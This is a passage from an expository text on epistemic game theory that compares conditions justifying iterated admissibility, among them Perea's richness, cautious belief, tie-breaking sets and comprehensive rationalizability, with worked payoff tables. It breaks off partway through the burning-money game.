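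This is a reasonable reading of the mathematics, but it makes RCAR harder to interpret. Even if we know everything Ann and Bob believe about each other's strategies and beliefs, at every order, we may not know whether they satisfy RCAR, because that also depends on which sets of types they must take seriously. Payoffs depend only on strategies, so nothing in the game itself indicates which sets these should be.

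The possibility theorem also falls short of the uniform condition that Brandenburger and colleagues wanted. The verbal description of the players' reasoning is the same for every game, but the structure that Keisler and Lee construct depends on the game's payoffs. They arrange the open sets to fit the rounds of removal in that game. Their paper leaves two questions open:

- Given the players' strategy sets, is there one complete structure that allows RCAR for every game with those strategies? Such a structure might be the natural one for analysing all of these games.
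- Can every complete and continuous structure be obtained by adding open sets to a structure that allows RCAR? If so, reducing the required caution would always be enough to make RCAR possible, without changing anyone's beliefs.

### Other ways to reach the limit

*Admissibility and assumption* (Lee, 2016) defines RCAR for coherent hierarchies of lexicographic beliefs, without first representing them by types. In this setting, RCAR is possible and is a condition for iterated admissibility. The same collection of hierarchies works for all games with the same strategies, so it does not depend on the payoffs.

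The approach works because some coherent hierarchies have no corresponding type in any lexicographic type structure. A type has a fixed number of levels, so it cannot represent a hierarchy that needs more and more levels at higher orders. Keisler and Lee report that types cannot represent any of the hierarchies that satisfy RCAR in Lee's model. The impossibility theorem may therefore reflect the limits of types with finitely many levels more than limits on what players could coherently believe. The drawback is that Ann's whole state of mind is no longer one finite list of hypotheses.

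*Forcing Iterated Admissibility in Strategic Belief Models* (2012) weakens completeness instead. In its models, a type specifies which of the opponent's pairs are possible, without assigning probabilities. Such models cannot contain a type for every set of pairs, because any collection has more subsets than members. The paper requires only "rationality-completeness", which roughly means that every admissible strategy is optimal for some type, both in the whole game and in each smaller game. It argues that if a model meets this condition and some states satisfy RCAR, the strategies in those states are the iteratively admissible ones. To obtain such states, it adds new "generic" types to the model by forcing, a technique Paul Cohen invented to prove that the usual axioms of set theory do not settle the continuum hypothesis.

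This result has much less bearing on the original problem than its title suggests. In these models, a player assumes an event only if the pairs they consider possible are exactly those in the event. A type can therefore assume only one event. It cannot assume both "Bob is rational" and "Bob is rational and assumes Ann is rational" unless the two events coincide. But they must differ whenever the second round of removal eliminates one of Bob's strategies, the case iterated admissibility is meant to cover.

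Rationality-completeness is also too demanding for some games. Suppose Ann has a safe strategy that always yields 2 and two risky ones, each of which yields 3 against a different one of Bob's two columns and 0 against the other. The safe strategy is admissible, since it is the best reply when the columns are equally likely. But it is not a best reply to either column alone, so no type in a model without probabilities can justify it.

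### Completeness and strict dominance

Complete structures can also fail to reach the limit when players hold ordinary probability-1 beliefs. The standard result is that in a complete structure, rationality and common belief in rationality allow exactly the strategies that survive repeated removal of strictly dominated ones. In *Iterated Dominance Revisited*, Friedenberg and Keisler (2020) use the following game to show that this is false without further conditions.

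| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

R is strictly dominated, and D is strictly dominated once R is removed, which leaves U, M, L and C. One type for each player is enough to justify U, with Ann certain of L and Bob certain of U. Yet this game has a complete and continuous structure in which no state satisfies rationality and common belief in rationality.

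The structure's types are again infinite sequences of natural numbers. The first number determines which of the player's strategies are optimal for that type. The second limits how many orders of belief in rationality the type satisfies. A type passes step 2 only if its second number is at least 2, step 3 only if it is at least 3, and so on. For every finite order, some types pass, and the strategies they can play are exactly those that survive the corresponding number of rounds. But every type fails at some step, because its second number is finite. Friedenberg and Keisler choose the beliefs to fit this pattern while still including every possible belief about the opponent's strategies and types.

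The structure must therefore leave out some hierarchies, including the simple one in which Ann is certain of L, certain that Bob is certain of U, and so on. For any finite order, the structure has a type that agrees with this hierarchy up to that order, but no type agrees with it at every order. A structure can thus have a type for every belief about the opponent's types without having a type for every hierarchy of beliefs.

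Friedenberg and Keisler construct such a structure for every game in which neither player has a strategy that is optimal under all beliefs. They also construct complete structures with compact type sets but discontinuous beliefs, and the same failure occurs there. Compactness guarantees that the sets in any shrinking sequence of non-empty closed sets have a point in common. The standard result holds in any complete structure that is both compact and continuous, and in any structure that contains all the hierarchies found in finite type structures.

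If the type sets are Polish, a complete structure contains every belief of each finite order. Without that condition, the usual axioms of set theory are not strong enough to prove that a complete structure contains even all second-order beliefs.

For strict dominance, which uses probability-1 belief, continuity and compactness together ensure that players can satisfy every order of reasoning at once. This remedy does not carry over to weak dominance, which uses assumption instead, because continuity in a complete structure makes that impossible.

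## Perea's formulation: the required types written into the definition

In the outside-option game, common assumption of rationality led to (U, L) when the only type of Ann that Bob considered possible expected L. Brandenburger and colleagues prevented this by including a type for every full-support belief in the type structure. In the textbook *Epistemic Game Theory: Reasoning and Choice* (2012), Perea keeps the number of types finite and changes the definition of assumption instead. Under this definition, a player who assumes that the opponent is rational must consider possible, for each strategy the opponent could rationally play, a type that justifies it.

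### The definition

Perea's definition applies to cautious types, which rule out none of the opponent's strategies for any type they consider possible. It has two conditions, which Perea calls richness and optimality:

- **Richness:** For every strategy of Bob's that is optimal for some cautious type, whether or not that type is in the model, Ann considers possible a cautious type for which it is optimal.
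- **Optimality:** Ann considers every pair of a cautious type and a strategy optimal for it infinitely more likely than every other pair.

This is 1-fold assumption of rationality. For (n + 1)-fold assumption, both conditions refer only to cautious types that express k-fold assumption for every k from 1 to n. Richness then requires that if a strategy of Bob's is optimal for some such type, whether or not that type is in the model, Ann considers possible a type of this kind for which the strategy is optimal. Optimality requires her to rank every pair of such a type and a strategy optimal for it ahead of all other pairs. A type expresses common assumption of rationality if it expresses n-fold assumption for every n.

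The definition is not circular, because each fold refers only to the folds before it.

### Three folds in the outside-option game

In this game, U gives both players 2, (M, L) gives Ann 1 and Bob 3, (D, R) gives Ann 3 and Bob 1, and the other outcomes give both nothing. Iterated admissibility removes M, then L, then U.

Four types are enough to apply Perea's definition. Each has the name of its optimal strategy in lower case.

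| Type | Primary hypothesis | Secondary hypothesis | Third hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's u** | (L, l) | (R, r) | Bob's other two pairs, equally likely |
| **Ann's d** | (R, r) | (L, l) | Bob's other two pairs, equally likely |
| **Bob's l** | (U, u) | (M, u) | Ann's other four pairs, equally likely |
| **Bob's r** | (D, d) | (U, u) | Ann's other four pairs, equally likely |

All four types are cautious, and the rational pairs are (U, u), (D, d), (L, l) and (R, r). M is not optimal for any type in any model, because U strictly dominates it.

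At the first fold, Ann has to allow for a type that plays L and a type that plays R, and put (L, l) and (R, r) before Bob's other pairs. Ann's types u and d both do this. Bob has to put (U, u) and (D, d) before Ann's other pairs. His type r does this, but l puts (M, u) before (D, d), so it fails. No type outside the model can pass this fold and have L as an optimal choice either, because it would have to consider D before M, which would make R better than L.

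Only Bob's type r passed the first fold, so in the second fold Ann's types must put (R, r) before everything else. Type d does, but type u expects L and fails. Both of Ann's types passed the first fold, so Bob's requirement stays the same and r passes again.

At the third fold, Ann's only remaining type is d, so Bob must now put (D, d) before everything else, including (U, u). Bob's type r meets this requirement. Ann's requirement has not changed, and d meets it.

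Nothing changes after this, so d and r express common assumption of rationality, and the outcome is (D, R). The table shows how the folds correspond to rounds of removal.

| Requirement | Types that pass | Their optimal strategies | Rounds survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | u, d, l, r | U, D, L, R | 1 |
| Caution and the first fold | u, d, r | U, D, R | 2 |
| Caution and the first two folds | d, r | D, R | 3 |
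| Caution and the first three folds | d, r | D, R | 4 |

Every fold has to be checked separately. If r put (M, u) before (U, u), it would still meet the conditions for the third fold, because (D, d) would still come first, but it would not meet those for the first fold.

The structure that led to (U, L) fails at the first fold. It has only one type of Bob, which considers just one type of Ann possible, and D is not optimal for that type of Ann. D would be optimal for a type of Ann that expects R, and the richness condition counts that type even though the structure does not contain it.

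Adding such a type was enough for Brandenburger and colleagues' version of common assumption to give (D, R), but not for Perea's. In that larger structure, Ann still considers possible only a type of Bob that plays R, so she has no type that justifies L. In this game, Perea's richness condition requires more types than are needed to predict (D, R).

### Why each fold matches one round

Perea states the theorem that players can rationally choose a strategy under common assumption of rationality exactly when it survives iterated admissibility, and credits Brandenburger and colleagues with the result on which the theorem is based. The argument proceeds one fold at a time, showing that a strategy survives n + 1 rounds of elimination exactly when it is optimal for a cautious type that expresses every fold of assumption of rationality up to n.

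Caution alone gives the first round, since a strategy is optimal for some cautious belief exactly when it is admissible. Suppose that Bₙ, the set of Bob's strategies that survive n rounds, contains exactly the strategies that are optimal for his types that pass the first n − 1 folds. If a type of Ann's also passes the nth fold, richness ensures that she considers all of these strategies in rational pairs, and optimality ensures that those pairs come before all others. Her first few hypotheses therefore give positive probability to exactly the strategies in Bₙ. Any strategy optimal for her is a best reply to some mixture of these hypotheses, so no strategy weakly dominates it against Bₙ, and it survives the next round.

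If richness failed, her early hypotheses might omit a strategy in Bₙ. If optimality failed, they might include a strategy that the procedure has already removed.

For the converse, suppose Ann's strategy s survives n + 1 rounds. Her type can use the distributions from Brandenburger and colleagues' proof in the same order, from νₙ down to ν₀. Each νᵢ covers exactly the strategies in Bᵢ, and s is a best reply to it. The hypothesis based on νᵢ covers all the rational pairs whose types pass i − 1 folds, and the last hypothesis, based on ν₀, covers every pair.

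Perea's hypotheses may overlap, so the same pair can appear in several of them. Brandenburger and colleagues had to find new types at each level to keep the hypotheses from overlapping. In Perea's formulation, one type for each admissible strategy is enough, and each type is built from the last round that its strategy survives. The outside-option game needs two types for each player, and the game of announcing numbers from 0 to 100 needs fifty.

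Asheim and Perea's likelihood orderings allow the same calculation without types. An ordering assumes a set of strategies if every strategy in the set comes before every strategy outside it. Each round keeps only the orderings that assume all the sets found in earlier rounds.

In the outside-option game, Bob starts with 13 orderings of Ann's three strategies. Once he assumes {U, D}, three remain, all with M last. R is better than L under each, so Ann must put R before L, which makes D her only choice. When Bob also assumes {D}, the only ordering left is D, then U, then M. If he had to assume only the latest set, {D}, he could also rank M before U.

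### How this avoids the impossibility theorem

In a complete and continuous structure, Ann would need another hypothesis for every order of reasoning. In a finite model, types can drop out only finitely many times, so a finite list of hypotheses can cover every order of reasoning. Ann also compares individual pairs, so the definition does not depend on which sets of types are open.

Finiteness alone would not give iterated admissibility, since the structure that led to (U, L) is also finite. The reference to types outside the model rules out that result by determining which strategies Ann must be able to explain. A finite game has finitely many strategies, and she needs only one explanation for each, so she does not have to consider every belief that could justify them.

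Ann can therefore rule out most of what Bob might believe. Type d, for example, is certain that Bob is either l or r. This fits the view of Barelli and Galanis (2010), who argue in *Admissibility and Event-Rationality* that the impossibility theorem suggests iterated admissibility requires players to have prior knowledge about each other. Perea's theorem shows that a suitable restriction on beliefs is enough for common assumption, but not that a restriction is necessary. The later discovery of complete structures that allow common assumption is evidence that it is not.

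### Richness by decree

One can object that the definition builds in the variety of beliefs that the result needs. Suppose again that Ann and Bob come from a community where nobody expects R. Bob may be as confident as possible that Ann is rational and that she expects L. Under Perea's definition, he still does not assume that she is rational, because he does not consider a type of Ann that expects R. The definition requires Bob to be open-minded about Ann's beliefs as well as confident that she is rational.

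At higher folds, the requirement also comes close to restating the procedure. By the theorem, the strategies that Ann must be able to explain at the nth fold are exactly those that survive n rounds. If an analyst replaced the reference to types outside the model with these strategies, the definition would mention iterated admissibility explicitly.

In Perea's defence, completeness is a stipulation too, and a much stronger one. There is also an independent reason to require richness at the first fold, because Ann cannot look for a rational explanation of a surprising choice if she has already ruled out every belief that would justify it.

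The objection is sound against the claim that iterated admissibility follows from confidence in rationality alone, but the outcome (U, L) had already refuted that claim. Perea's definition makes the additional requirement explicit and shows that it is modest, since a justification for each surviving strategy is enough.

Perfect equilibrium is the equilibrium counterpart of primary belief in rationality, and proper equilibrium is the counterpart of respect for preferences, but Perea notes that common assumption of rationality has none. In such an equilibrium, each player is certain of the other's belief. Richness usually rules out this certainty, because a single belief rarely makes all of a player's admissible strategies optimal. In the outside-option game, for example, the third fold requires Bob to consider a type of Ann's that passes the first two. That type expects R, so D is its only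 optimal strategy, and Bob must also consider a second type for which U is optimal.

### Doubt about payoffs instead of rationality

In Perea's models, a cautious player has to consider irrational choices possible, even if only in later hypotheses. Liu's *Characterizing Assumption of Rationality by Incomplete Information* (2018) removes this need by letting players doubt each other's payoffs. Each type has a payoff function as well as a belief. If a strategy would be irrational for Bob with the payoffs in the table, Ann can explain it by supposing his payoffs are different. She can then be certain that he is rational without excluding any of his strategies.

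Liu illustrates the construction with a game from Perea's textbook. Bob is going to the cinema and will choose the film. Ann can call him to join, but she enjoys the evening only if he chooses the film she likes.

| | Ann's favourite | Bob's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **Call** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Don't call** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Calling weakly dominates not calling, but Ann has no reason to call if she is certain that Bob will choose his own favourite. She does call if her secondary hypothesis is that he chooses hers. Under lexicographic doubt about his rationality, that choice is a mistake. In Liu's version, Bob chooses her favourite because his payoffs differ from those in the table. For example, he might get 2 from her favourite if she calls and 0 if she doesn't, and 1 from his own favourite in either case. Choosing her favourite is then rational, since he expects her to call.

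Liu's theorem is that a strategy is iteratively admissible exactly when it is optimal for some type that has the payoffs in the table and meets these conditions, stated here for Ann:

- **Caution:** For every belief that Ann thinks Bob may hold and every strategy of his, she considers it possible that he holds this belief and plays this strategy, with some payoff function.
- **Belief in rationality:** She considers possible only pairs in which the strategy is optimal for the type's belief and payoffs.
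- **Priority of the original payoffs:** She considers pairs in which Bob's type is cautious and has the payoffs in the table infinitely more likely than all other pairs.
- **Support for good choices:** For every strategy of Bob's that is optimal for some cautious type with the payoffs in the table, in the model or not, she considers such a type possible.

Ann must be certain that Bob also meets the conditions of caution and belief in rationality, that he is certain she meets them, and so on. The other two conditions build up fold by fold, as in Perea's definition. In the cinema example, Ann puts Bob's original payoffs first, and they support his only good choice. The same is true of Bob's belief about Ann, so the conditions hold at every fold.

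To prove the theorem, Liu translates between the two kinds of model. Liu ranks the strategies of each of Perea's types from best to worst and makes a copy of the type for each position in the ranking. All the copies have the same belief, but each has payoffs that make the strategies in its position optimal. The copy for the best strategies keeps the original payoffs. Wherever another player's belief pairs a strategy with the original type, Liu replaces that type with the copy for which the strategy is optimal. To translate back, Liu merges all types that have the same belief.

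The support condition is Perea's richness condition in a new form, so the objection about richness applies here too. In the longer paper on the same approach, Liu argues that caution can be weaker, requiring only that each of Bob's strategies appear somewhere in Ann's belief, not that it be paired with every belief she thinks he may hold. Liu also shows that if priority and support are replaced by the simpler requirement that Ann's primary hypothesis contain only the original payoffs, then caution and belief in rationality at every level lead to the strategies that survive the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure.

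The conditions for iterated admissibility need a small change when Bob's strategies tie. Suppose he always gets 1 from L or R and 0 from X. Both L and R are optimal for any type with these payoffs, so Ann meets the support condition if she considers such a type possible, even if she pairs it only with L. She can then pair R with different payoffs and rank it after X. This ranking could justify a strategy that ties with another against L, does better against X and worse against R, although iterated admissibility would remove that strategy once X was gone. Perea's definition avoids this problem because R paired with the original type is a rational pair and must come before X. Requiring Ann to consider each good strategy together with a type that supports it would fix Liu's version.

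With that repair, doubts about rationality and doubts about payoffs justify the same strategies. As Liu points out, someone who sees only Ann's choice cannot tell which kind of doubt she has.

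## Other epistemic conditions for iterated admissibility

Unless both players are indifferent, common assumption of rationality is impossible in any complete and continuous type structure. Keisler and Lee found other complete structures in which it is possible, but these depend on the game's payoffs. Several theorists have therefore looked for a different condition. Most still aim to justify iterated admissibility but change what it means for Ann to be confident that Bob is rational. Others start from the players' beliefs and accept whatever procedure follows.

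### Weak assumption

To assume that Bob is rational, Ann has to take account of every open part of that event, including parts that differ only in what Bob believes. Yang (2015), in *Weak assumption and iterative admissibility*, considers only the parts defined by Bob's strategies. Emiliano Catonini had introduced the same notion in 2013. Under an LCPS, Ann weakly assumes an event E if there is a level j such that

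1. E has probability 1 at every level up to j,
2. E has probability 0 at every later level, and
3. for every strategy that Bob plays somewhere in E, the part of E where he plays it has positive probability at one of the levels up to j.

Only the third condition differs from the test for assumption. The new version still excludes the example that made a third condition necessary. In that example, Bob could rationally play C only if he was one particular type, and Ann gave that type probability zero. "Bob is rational and plays C" is a part defined by a strategy, so the new condition requires Ann to give it positive probability.

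Ann needs far fewer hypotheses if she weakly assumes events instead of assuming them. Two events that she assumes at the same level must have the same closure, but if she weakly assumes them at the same level, they only have to contain the same strategies. In a finite game, the set of surviving strategies stops shrinking after finitely many rounds, so a single level can cover all the remaining orders of reasoning.

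Perea's type r in the outside-option game is an example. Bob's primary hypothesis is that Ann plays D because she expects R, his secondary hypothesis is that she plays U because she expects L, and he ranks her irrational choices last. A complete structure has infinitely many other types of Ann for which U or D is rational. Bob would have to take all of them into account, at least approximately, to assume that she is rational, but he only has to cover U and D to weakly assume it, and his first two hypotheses do that. D is Ann's only remaining strategy from the third step on, so his primary hypothesis is enough for those steps.

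Keisler and Lee report that Yang, and separately Catonini and De Vito in 2014, built type structures that allow this weaker kind of common reasoning for every game. The players' strategies are then the iteratively admissible ones. These structures are continuous, so common assumption itself is impossible in them.

Weak assumption also retains Strict Determination, one of the two preference axioms underlying assumption, and weakens only the other, Nontriviality. Under Strict Determination, any strict preference that Ann has given the event must also be her preference overall.

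Strict Determination has a drawback in Battigalli's game, where Bob should avoid L but is indifferent between C and R. Ann can justify the iteratively admissible strategy D if her primary hypothesis is that C and R are equally likely and her secondary hypothesis is that L and R are equally likely.

But with these beliefs, she does not weakly assume that Bob will play C or R. Let x pay 1 on R, and let y pay 1 on C and 2 on L. Both are worth 0.5 under her primary hypothesis. Under her secondary hypothesis, x is worth more than y given that Bob plays C or R, but overall y is worth 1 and x only 0.5. The payoff of y on L, which is outside the event, therefore reverses her preference.

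As with assumption, she can avoid this only by attributing R to an incautious type of Bob in her secondary hypothesis. Catonini and De Vito conclude that weak assumption cannot justify iterated admissibility in general if every type in the structure is cautious, which here means that no type rules out any of the opponent's strategies.

### Cautious belief

Catonini and De Vito propose cautious belief, which removes this problem by dropping the second condition of weak assumption. After level j, Ann may combine the event with its complement in any way, as she does with R and L above.

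Ann cautiously believes an event if, for each strategy that Bob plays in it, she would rather bet on the part of the event where he plays it than on the event's failure, whatever the prizes. With the beliefs above, she would rather have a cent if Bob plays C than a million dollars if he plays L, and the same is true of R. Catonini and De Vito also give an axiom to replace Strict Determination. For acts x and y whose payoffs depend only on Bob's strategy, it requires Ann to prefer x to y overall if x weakly dominates y on the event. In the example, y is better than x on C, so x does not weakly dominate y on C and R, and the axiom allows her to prefer y.

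Catonini and De Vito's main theorem, published in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* in 2024, concerns type structures that contain every belief hierarchy found in any finite type structure. In these structures, m orders of cautious belief in cautious rationality lead to exactly the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of iterated admissibility, and all orders together lead to the iteratively admissible strategies. The universal structure, which contains all coherent hierarchies of lexicographic beliefs, is one such structure. It depends on the players' strategies but not on their payoffs, so the same structure works for every game with those strategies.

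The proof starts with a finite structure, much like Perea's, that has one type for each admissible strategy. In this structure, each order of reasoning matches a round of removal. The next step is to find the types with the same hierarchies in the larger structure. More of Bob's types satisfy each order of reasoning there, and Ann has to cautiously believe the larger event they form.

Cautious belief in an event extends to a larger event if the larger one contains no new strategies, but otherwise it may not. By induction, Bob's extra types add no new strategies, so Ann's type still cautiously believes the larger event. This argument would fail for assumption, because the extra types add new open parts to the event, and her belief might not cover them.

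Caution can also be transparent, meaning that both players are cautious, each is certain of this, each is certain that the other is certain, and so on. The theorem still holds if the players are rational, their caution is transparent, and they have common cautious belief in both conditions. Ann can then rule out that Bob is incautious. In some games, she cannot do this under justifications based on assumption or weak assumption.

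The result depends on which hierarchies the structure contains. Catonini and De Vito adapt Friedenberg and Keisler's construction to show that any finite game in which each player has at least two strategies has a complete and continuous structure where common cautious belief in cautious rationality is impossible. Every finite order of this belief is still possible there, and yields the strategies that survive the corresponding number of rounds of elimination. Compactness solves the problem for ordinary probabilities but is unavailable here, because lexicographic beliefs can have any finite number of levels and the set of all such beliefs is not compact.

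Dale Stahl had anticipated the logic of cautious belief in 1995 without using type structures. In his lexicographic rationalizability, each round keeps the strategies that are optimal under some full-support lexicographic belief. For every earlier round, this belief must rank the opponent's surviving strategies ahead of those eliminated by then. Stahl proved that the strategies left after each round are the same as under iterated admissibility. Cautious belief adds the missing explanation of why players would rank strategies this way.

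However, it is a weaker form of confidence than assumption. In Battigalli's game, Ann can prefer one strategy to another on the condition that Bob is rational, but what happens if he plays L can reverse her overall preference. This seems acceptable if confidence in Bob's rationality means being willing to bet on it at any odds, but not if it means that his irrationality should only break ties.

### Tie-breaking sets

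In Barelli and Galanis's model, each of Ann's types has, instead of a lexicographic belief, one ordinary probability distribution and a list of sets of Bob's strategies that she uses to break ties. Two of her strategies tie if they give her the same payoff against everything she thinks Bob might play. She is event-rational if her strategy is a best reply to her belief and passes a test for each set on the list. The strategy passes if, under some distribution that gives positive probability to exactly the strategies in that set, it does at least as well as every strategy it ties with.

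In Samuelson's game, Ann can therefore be certain that Bob will play L and still have a reason to reject B, because T and B both give her 1 against L but T is better against R. If her list includes the set of all Bob's strategies, she never plays a weakly dominated strategy. The strategy that dominates it does at least as well against what she expects, and if the two tie there, the dominating strategy wins the tie-break.

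In a complete structure, event-rationality and common belief in event-rationality lead to the strategies that survive the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure. In the outside-option game, for example, Bob can still play L. L and R tie if he is certain that Ann will play U, and L passes the test for the set {U, M, D} because a distribution can make M much more likely than D.

To reach iterated admissibility, Barelli and Galanis require validated belief. Bob has a validated belief in an event if he gives it probability 1 and his list includes the set of all strategies that Ann plays in that event. An event-rational Ann may play U or D, so his list must include {U, D}. If he expects only these strategies, L can be a best reply only when he is certain of U. L then ties with R but fails the test for {U, D} because R is better against D, so Bob plays R. At the next order, Ann expects R and plays D.

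In complete, continuous and compact structures, both kinds of common reasoning are possible. Such a structure does not depend on payoffs, so the same one can be used for every game with the same strategies. In smaller structures, common validated belief always leads to a self-admissible set, but some self-admissible sets never arise in this way. Barelli and Galanis also derive event-rationality and validated belief from preferences.

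The drawback is that the list is separate from what Ann believes. Her probabilities don't explain why {U, D} should be on Bob's list. It is there because validated belief requires it, and at each order this requirement adds the set of strategies that survived the previous round. As with Perea's richness condition, the definition comes close to restating the elimination procedure.

Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Strategic cautiousness as an expression of robustness to ambiguity*, give each player a set of ordinary beliefs, which makes the player's preferences incomplete. One belief in the set can exclude dominated strategies while another gives every strategy positive probability. They use this model to justify both iterated admissibility and self-admissible sets.

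### Knowing only that the other player is rational

Halpern and Pass (2018), in *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, work they first presented in 2009, use ordinary probabilities without a separate list. Their idea is that if all Ann knows about Bob is that he is rational to some order, she should not rule out any strategy consistent with that. She meets their condition of order k + 1 if

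- her strategy is a best reply to her belief,
- she gives probability 1 to Bob's meeting the condition of order k, and
- she gives positive probability to every strategy that he could play while meeting it, in this model or any other.

Everything meets the condition of order 0. In the outside-option game, Bob must therefore give U, M and D positive probability at order 1, and he may play L or R. At order 2, he gives positive probability only to U and D, so he plays R. At order 3, Ann is certain that Bob plays R, and she plays D.

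Halpern and Pass prove that a strategy survives k rounds of iterated admissibility exactly when, for every order up to k, there is a model in which the player uses the strategy and meets the condition of that order. A finite model is enough.

The condition needs a small correction, because the theorem fails in Asheim and Dufwenberg's game, where iterated admissibility selects (T, L). At order 3, Ann is certain that Bob will play L, and T and B both give her 1. At order 4, Bob must therefore give both T and B positive probability. L and R tie against T, and R is better against B, so he can no longer play L. The theorem holds if, at order k + 1, each player gives positive probability to exactly those of the opponent's strategies that are consistent with every order up to k. This excludes B, because Ann cannot play it at order 1.

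Even with this correction, in many games no single belief can meet the conditions of all orders. In the outside-option game, Bob has to consider M possible at order 1 and rule it out at order 2. Samuelson had pointed out this conflict between including and excluding strategies. In *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility Using an "All I Know" Operator*, Halpern and Pass (2019) acknowledge that their earlier work did not resolve it.

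They resolve it by adding a "plan of retreat". Bob believes that Ann is rational to order k, but if that is wrong, he believes that she is rational to order k − 1, and so on. At each stage, this is all he knows about her. Such a belief has several levels, so lexicographic probabilities are needed again, but finite models are still enough. Another version uses ordinary probabilities and makes the beliefs approximate, so that Bob is almost certain that Ann is rational to the highest order and gives small probabilities to the lower orders.

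The meaning of "all I know" depends on the language used to describe the other player. If the language only describes strategies, Ann has to consider every strategy consistent with Bob's rationality, and the model can be finite. If it also describes beliefs, she has to consider everything he might believe too, and the models become essentially complete type structures. Halpern and Pass thus connect Perea's requirement of one explanation per strategy with Brandenburger and colleagues' requirement of one type per belief, which had seemed unrelated.

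### Demoting strategies instead of deleting them

In *Comprehensive Rationalizability*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2019) chose conditions on beliefs that they considered sensible and studied the resulting predictions, rather than setting out to justify an existing procedure. Each of Bob's strategies appears in exactly one of the hypotheses that make up Ann's lexicographic belief. In each round, a strategy keeps its place only if it is optimal for a belief of this kind that puts the opponent's better strategies, as found in earlier rounds, before the rest. The other strategies are demoted, so the opponent considers them later but can still use them to break ties.

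The difference from iterated admissibility is clear in their variant of Battigalli's game, in which only Bob's payoffs have changed.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |

Iterated admissibility removes only L. D survives because it gives Ann 2, the same as U and M, when C and R are equally likely. Under comprehensive rationalizability, she still has to break this tie using her next hypothesis. Her primary hypothesis already includes C and R, so only L is left for the next one, and against L she gets 4 from U and 3 from D. D is therefore never optimal. Without D, R is better than C for Bob, and Ann's best reply to R is M, so comprehensive rationalizability predicts (M, R).

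Comprehensive rationalizability is not always the sharper of the two. In the next game, Ann has an extra strategy, N, and Bob has an extra strategy, S.

| | L | C | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **N** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

Both procedures first set L aside. Iterated admissibility then removes N, which D strictly dominates once L is gone. Next it removes S, which C weakly dominates once N is gone because C does better against D. This leaves U, M and D for Ann, and C and R for Bob.

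Comprehensive rationalizability demotes N and D in the same round, and the reason for demoting D is the same as before. Bob must then consider U and M first, but he may rank N and D in either order. C, R and S all give him a payoff of 1 against U and M. If he ranks N before D, S is his best choice. The procedure therefore keeps S, which iterated admissibility removes, and demotes D, which iterated admissibility keeps.

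Every finite game has comprehensively rationalizable strategies. Heifetz and colleagues prove that, in a universal type structure for beliefs of this kind, these strategies are exactly the ones that players use under rationality and common strategic assumption of rationality. The impossibility theorem does not rule out this result because caution applies to strategies and not to types, as in Catonini and De Vito's approach. Heifetz and colleagues also find that their procedure agrees with iterated admissibility in many economic applications.

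The results of Heifetz and colleagues depend heavily on the rule that hypotheses cannot overlap. D could be optimal if Ann could include R again, together with L, in her secondary hypothesis. They defend the rule as part of what they mean by confidence in rationality. If Bob plays a strategy that survives, Ann attributes it to his being rational and never to chance.

Dekel and colleagues found no compelling behavioural reason for requiring hypotheses not to overlap. Heifetz and colleagues report that Marciano Siniscalchi, one of those critics, told them the criticism concerned the logic of iterated admissibility, not their new concept. Still, the rule matters more for the new concept, because the prediction (M, R) does not hold without it, while Brandenburger and colleagues' theorems do.

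### Comparing the proposals

In choosing among these conditions, it helps to ask whether players can satisfy every order of reasoning at once, whether a single model works for all games with the same strategies, and whether an observer could, in principle, define the condition in terms of the players' preferences.

| Condition | All orders at once? | One model for all games with the same strategies? | Basis in preferences? |
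|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak assumption** | Yes | Yes | Yes, Strict Determination and a weaker form of Nontriviality |
| **Cautious belief** | Yes, if the structure has enough hierarchies | Yes | Yes, preferences between bets |
| **Event-rationality with validated belief** | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with separate tie-breaking sets |
| **"All I know"** | Not with a single ordinary belief in many games | The logical condition is the same, but the finite models depend on the game | No, it is defined in logical terms |
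| **Comprehensive rationalizability** | Yes, but it can select different strategies | Yes | Yes, the axioms for non-overlapping lexicographic beliefs |

Most of these proposals succeed because they require Ann to be cautious only about what Bob does, not about everything he might think. Heifetz and colleagues consider this natural, because types are more abstract than behaviour. Catonini and De Vito add that caution about strategies depends only on what players believe, whereas full support over types also depends on which sets of types the analyst treats as open. Both arguments seem sound for a theory of play, since Bob's beliefs affect Ann's payoff only through the strategy he chooses.

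Cautious belief comes closest to the uniform condition that Brandenburger and colleagues wanted. It yields iterated admissibility in one structure for all games with the same strategies, and unlike weak assumption, it lets players be certain of each other's caution. A theorist who thinks Bob's possible irrationality should at most break Ann's ties has a reason to prefer weak assumption, but under that condition, in games like Battigalli's, Ann cannot be certain that Bob is cautious.

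## Burning money and guessing games: predictions and how people play

Theorists justify iterated admissibility by assuming that players follow each other's reasoning for as many rounds as the game requires. In *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992) used the procedure to derive the odd prediction that if Ann can destroy some of her own payoff before a game, she gets her favourite outcome without destroying anything. Eric van Damme had published a similar example in 1989.

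### The burning-money game

Ann and Bob want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Ann chooses U or D, and Bob chooses L or R. Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1 at (U, L), Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3 at (D, R), and both get nothing otherwise. No strategy is weakly dominated, so iterated admissibility rules out no outcome.

Now suppose Ann can first burn 1 unit of her payoff, and Bob sees whether she does. In the table, the first letter of Bob's strategy is his choice if she keeps the money, and the second is his choice if she burns it.

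| | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep, U** | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep, D** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Burn, U** | 2, 1 | −1, 0 | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
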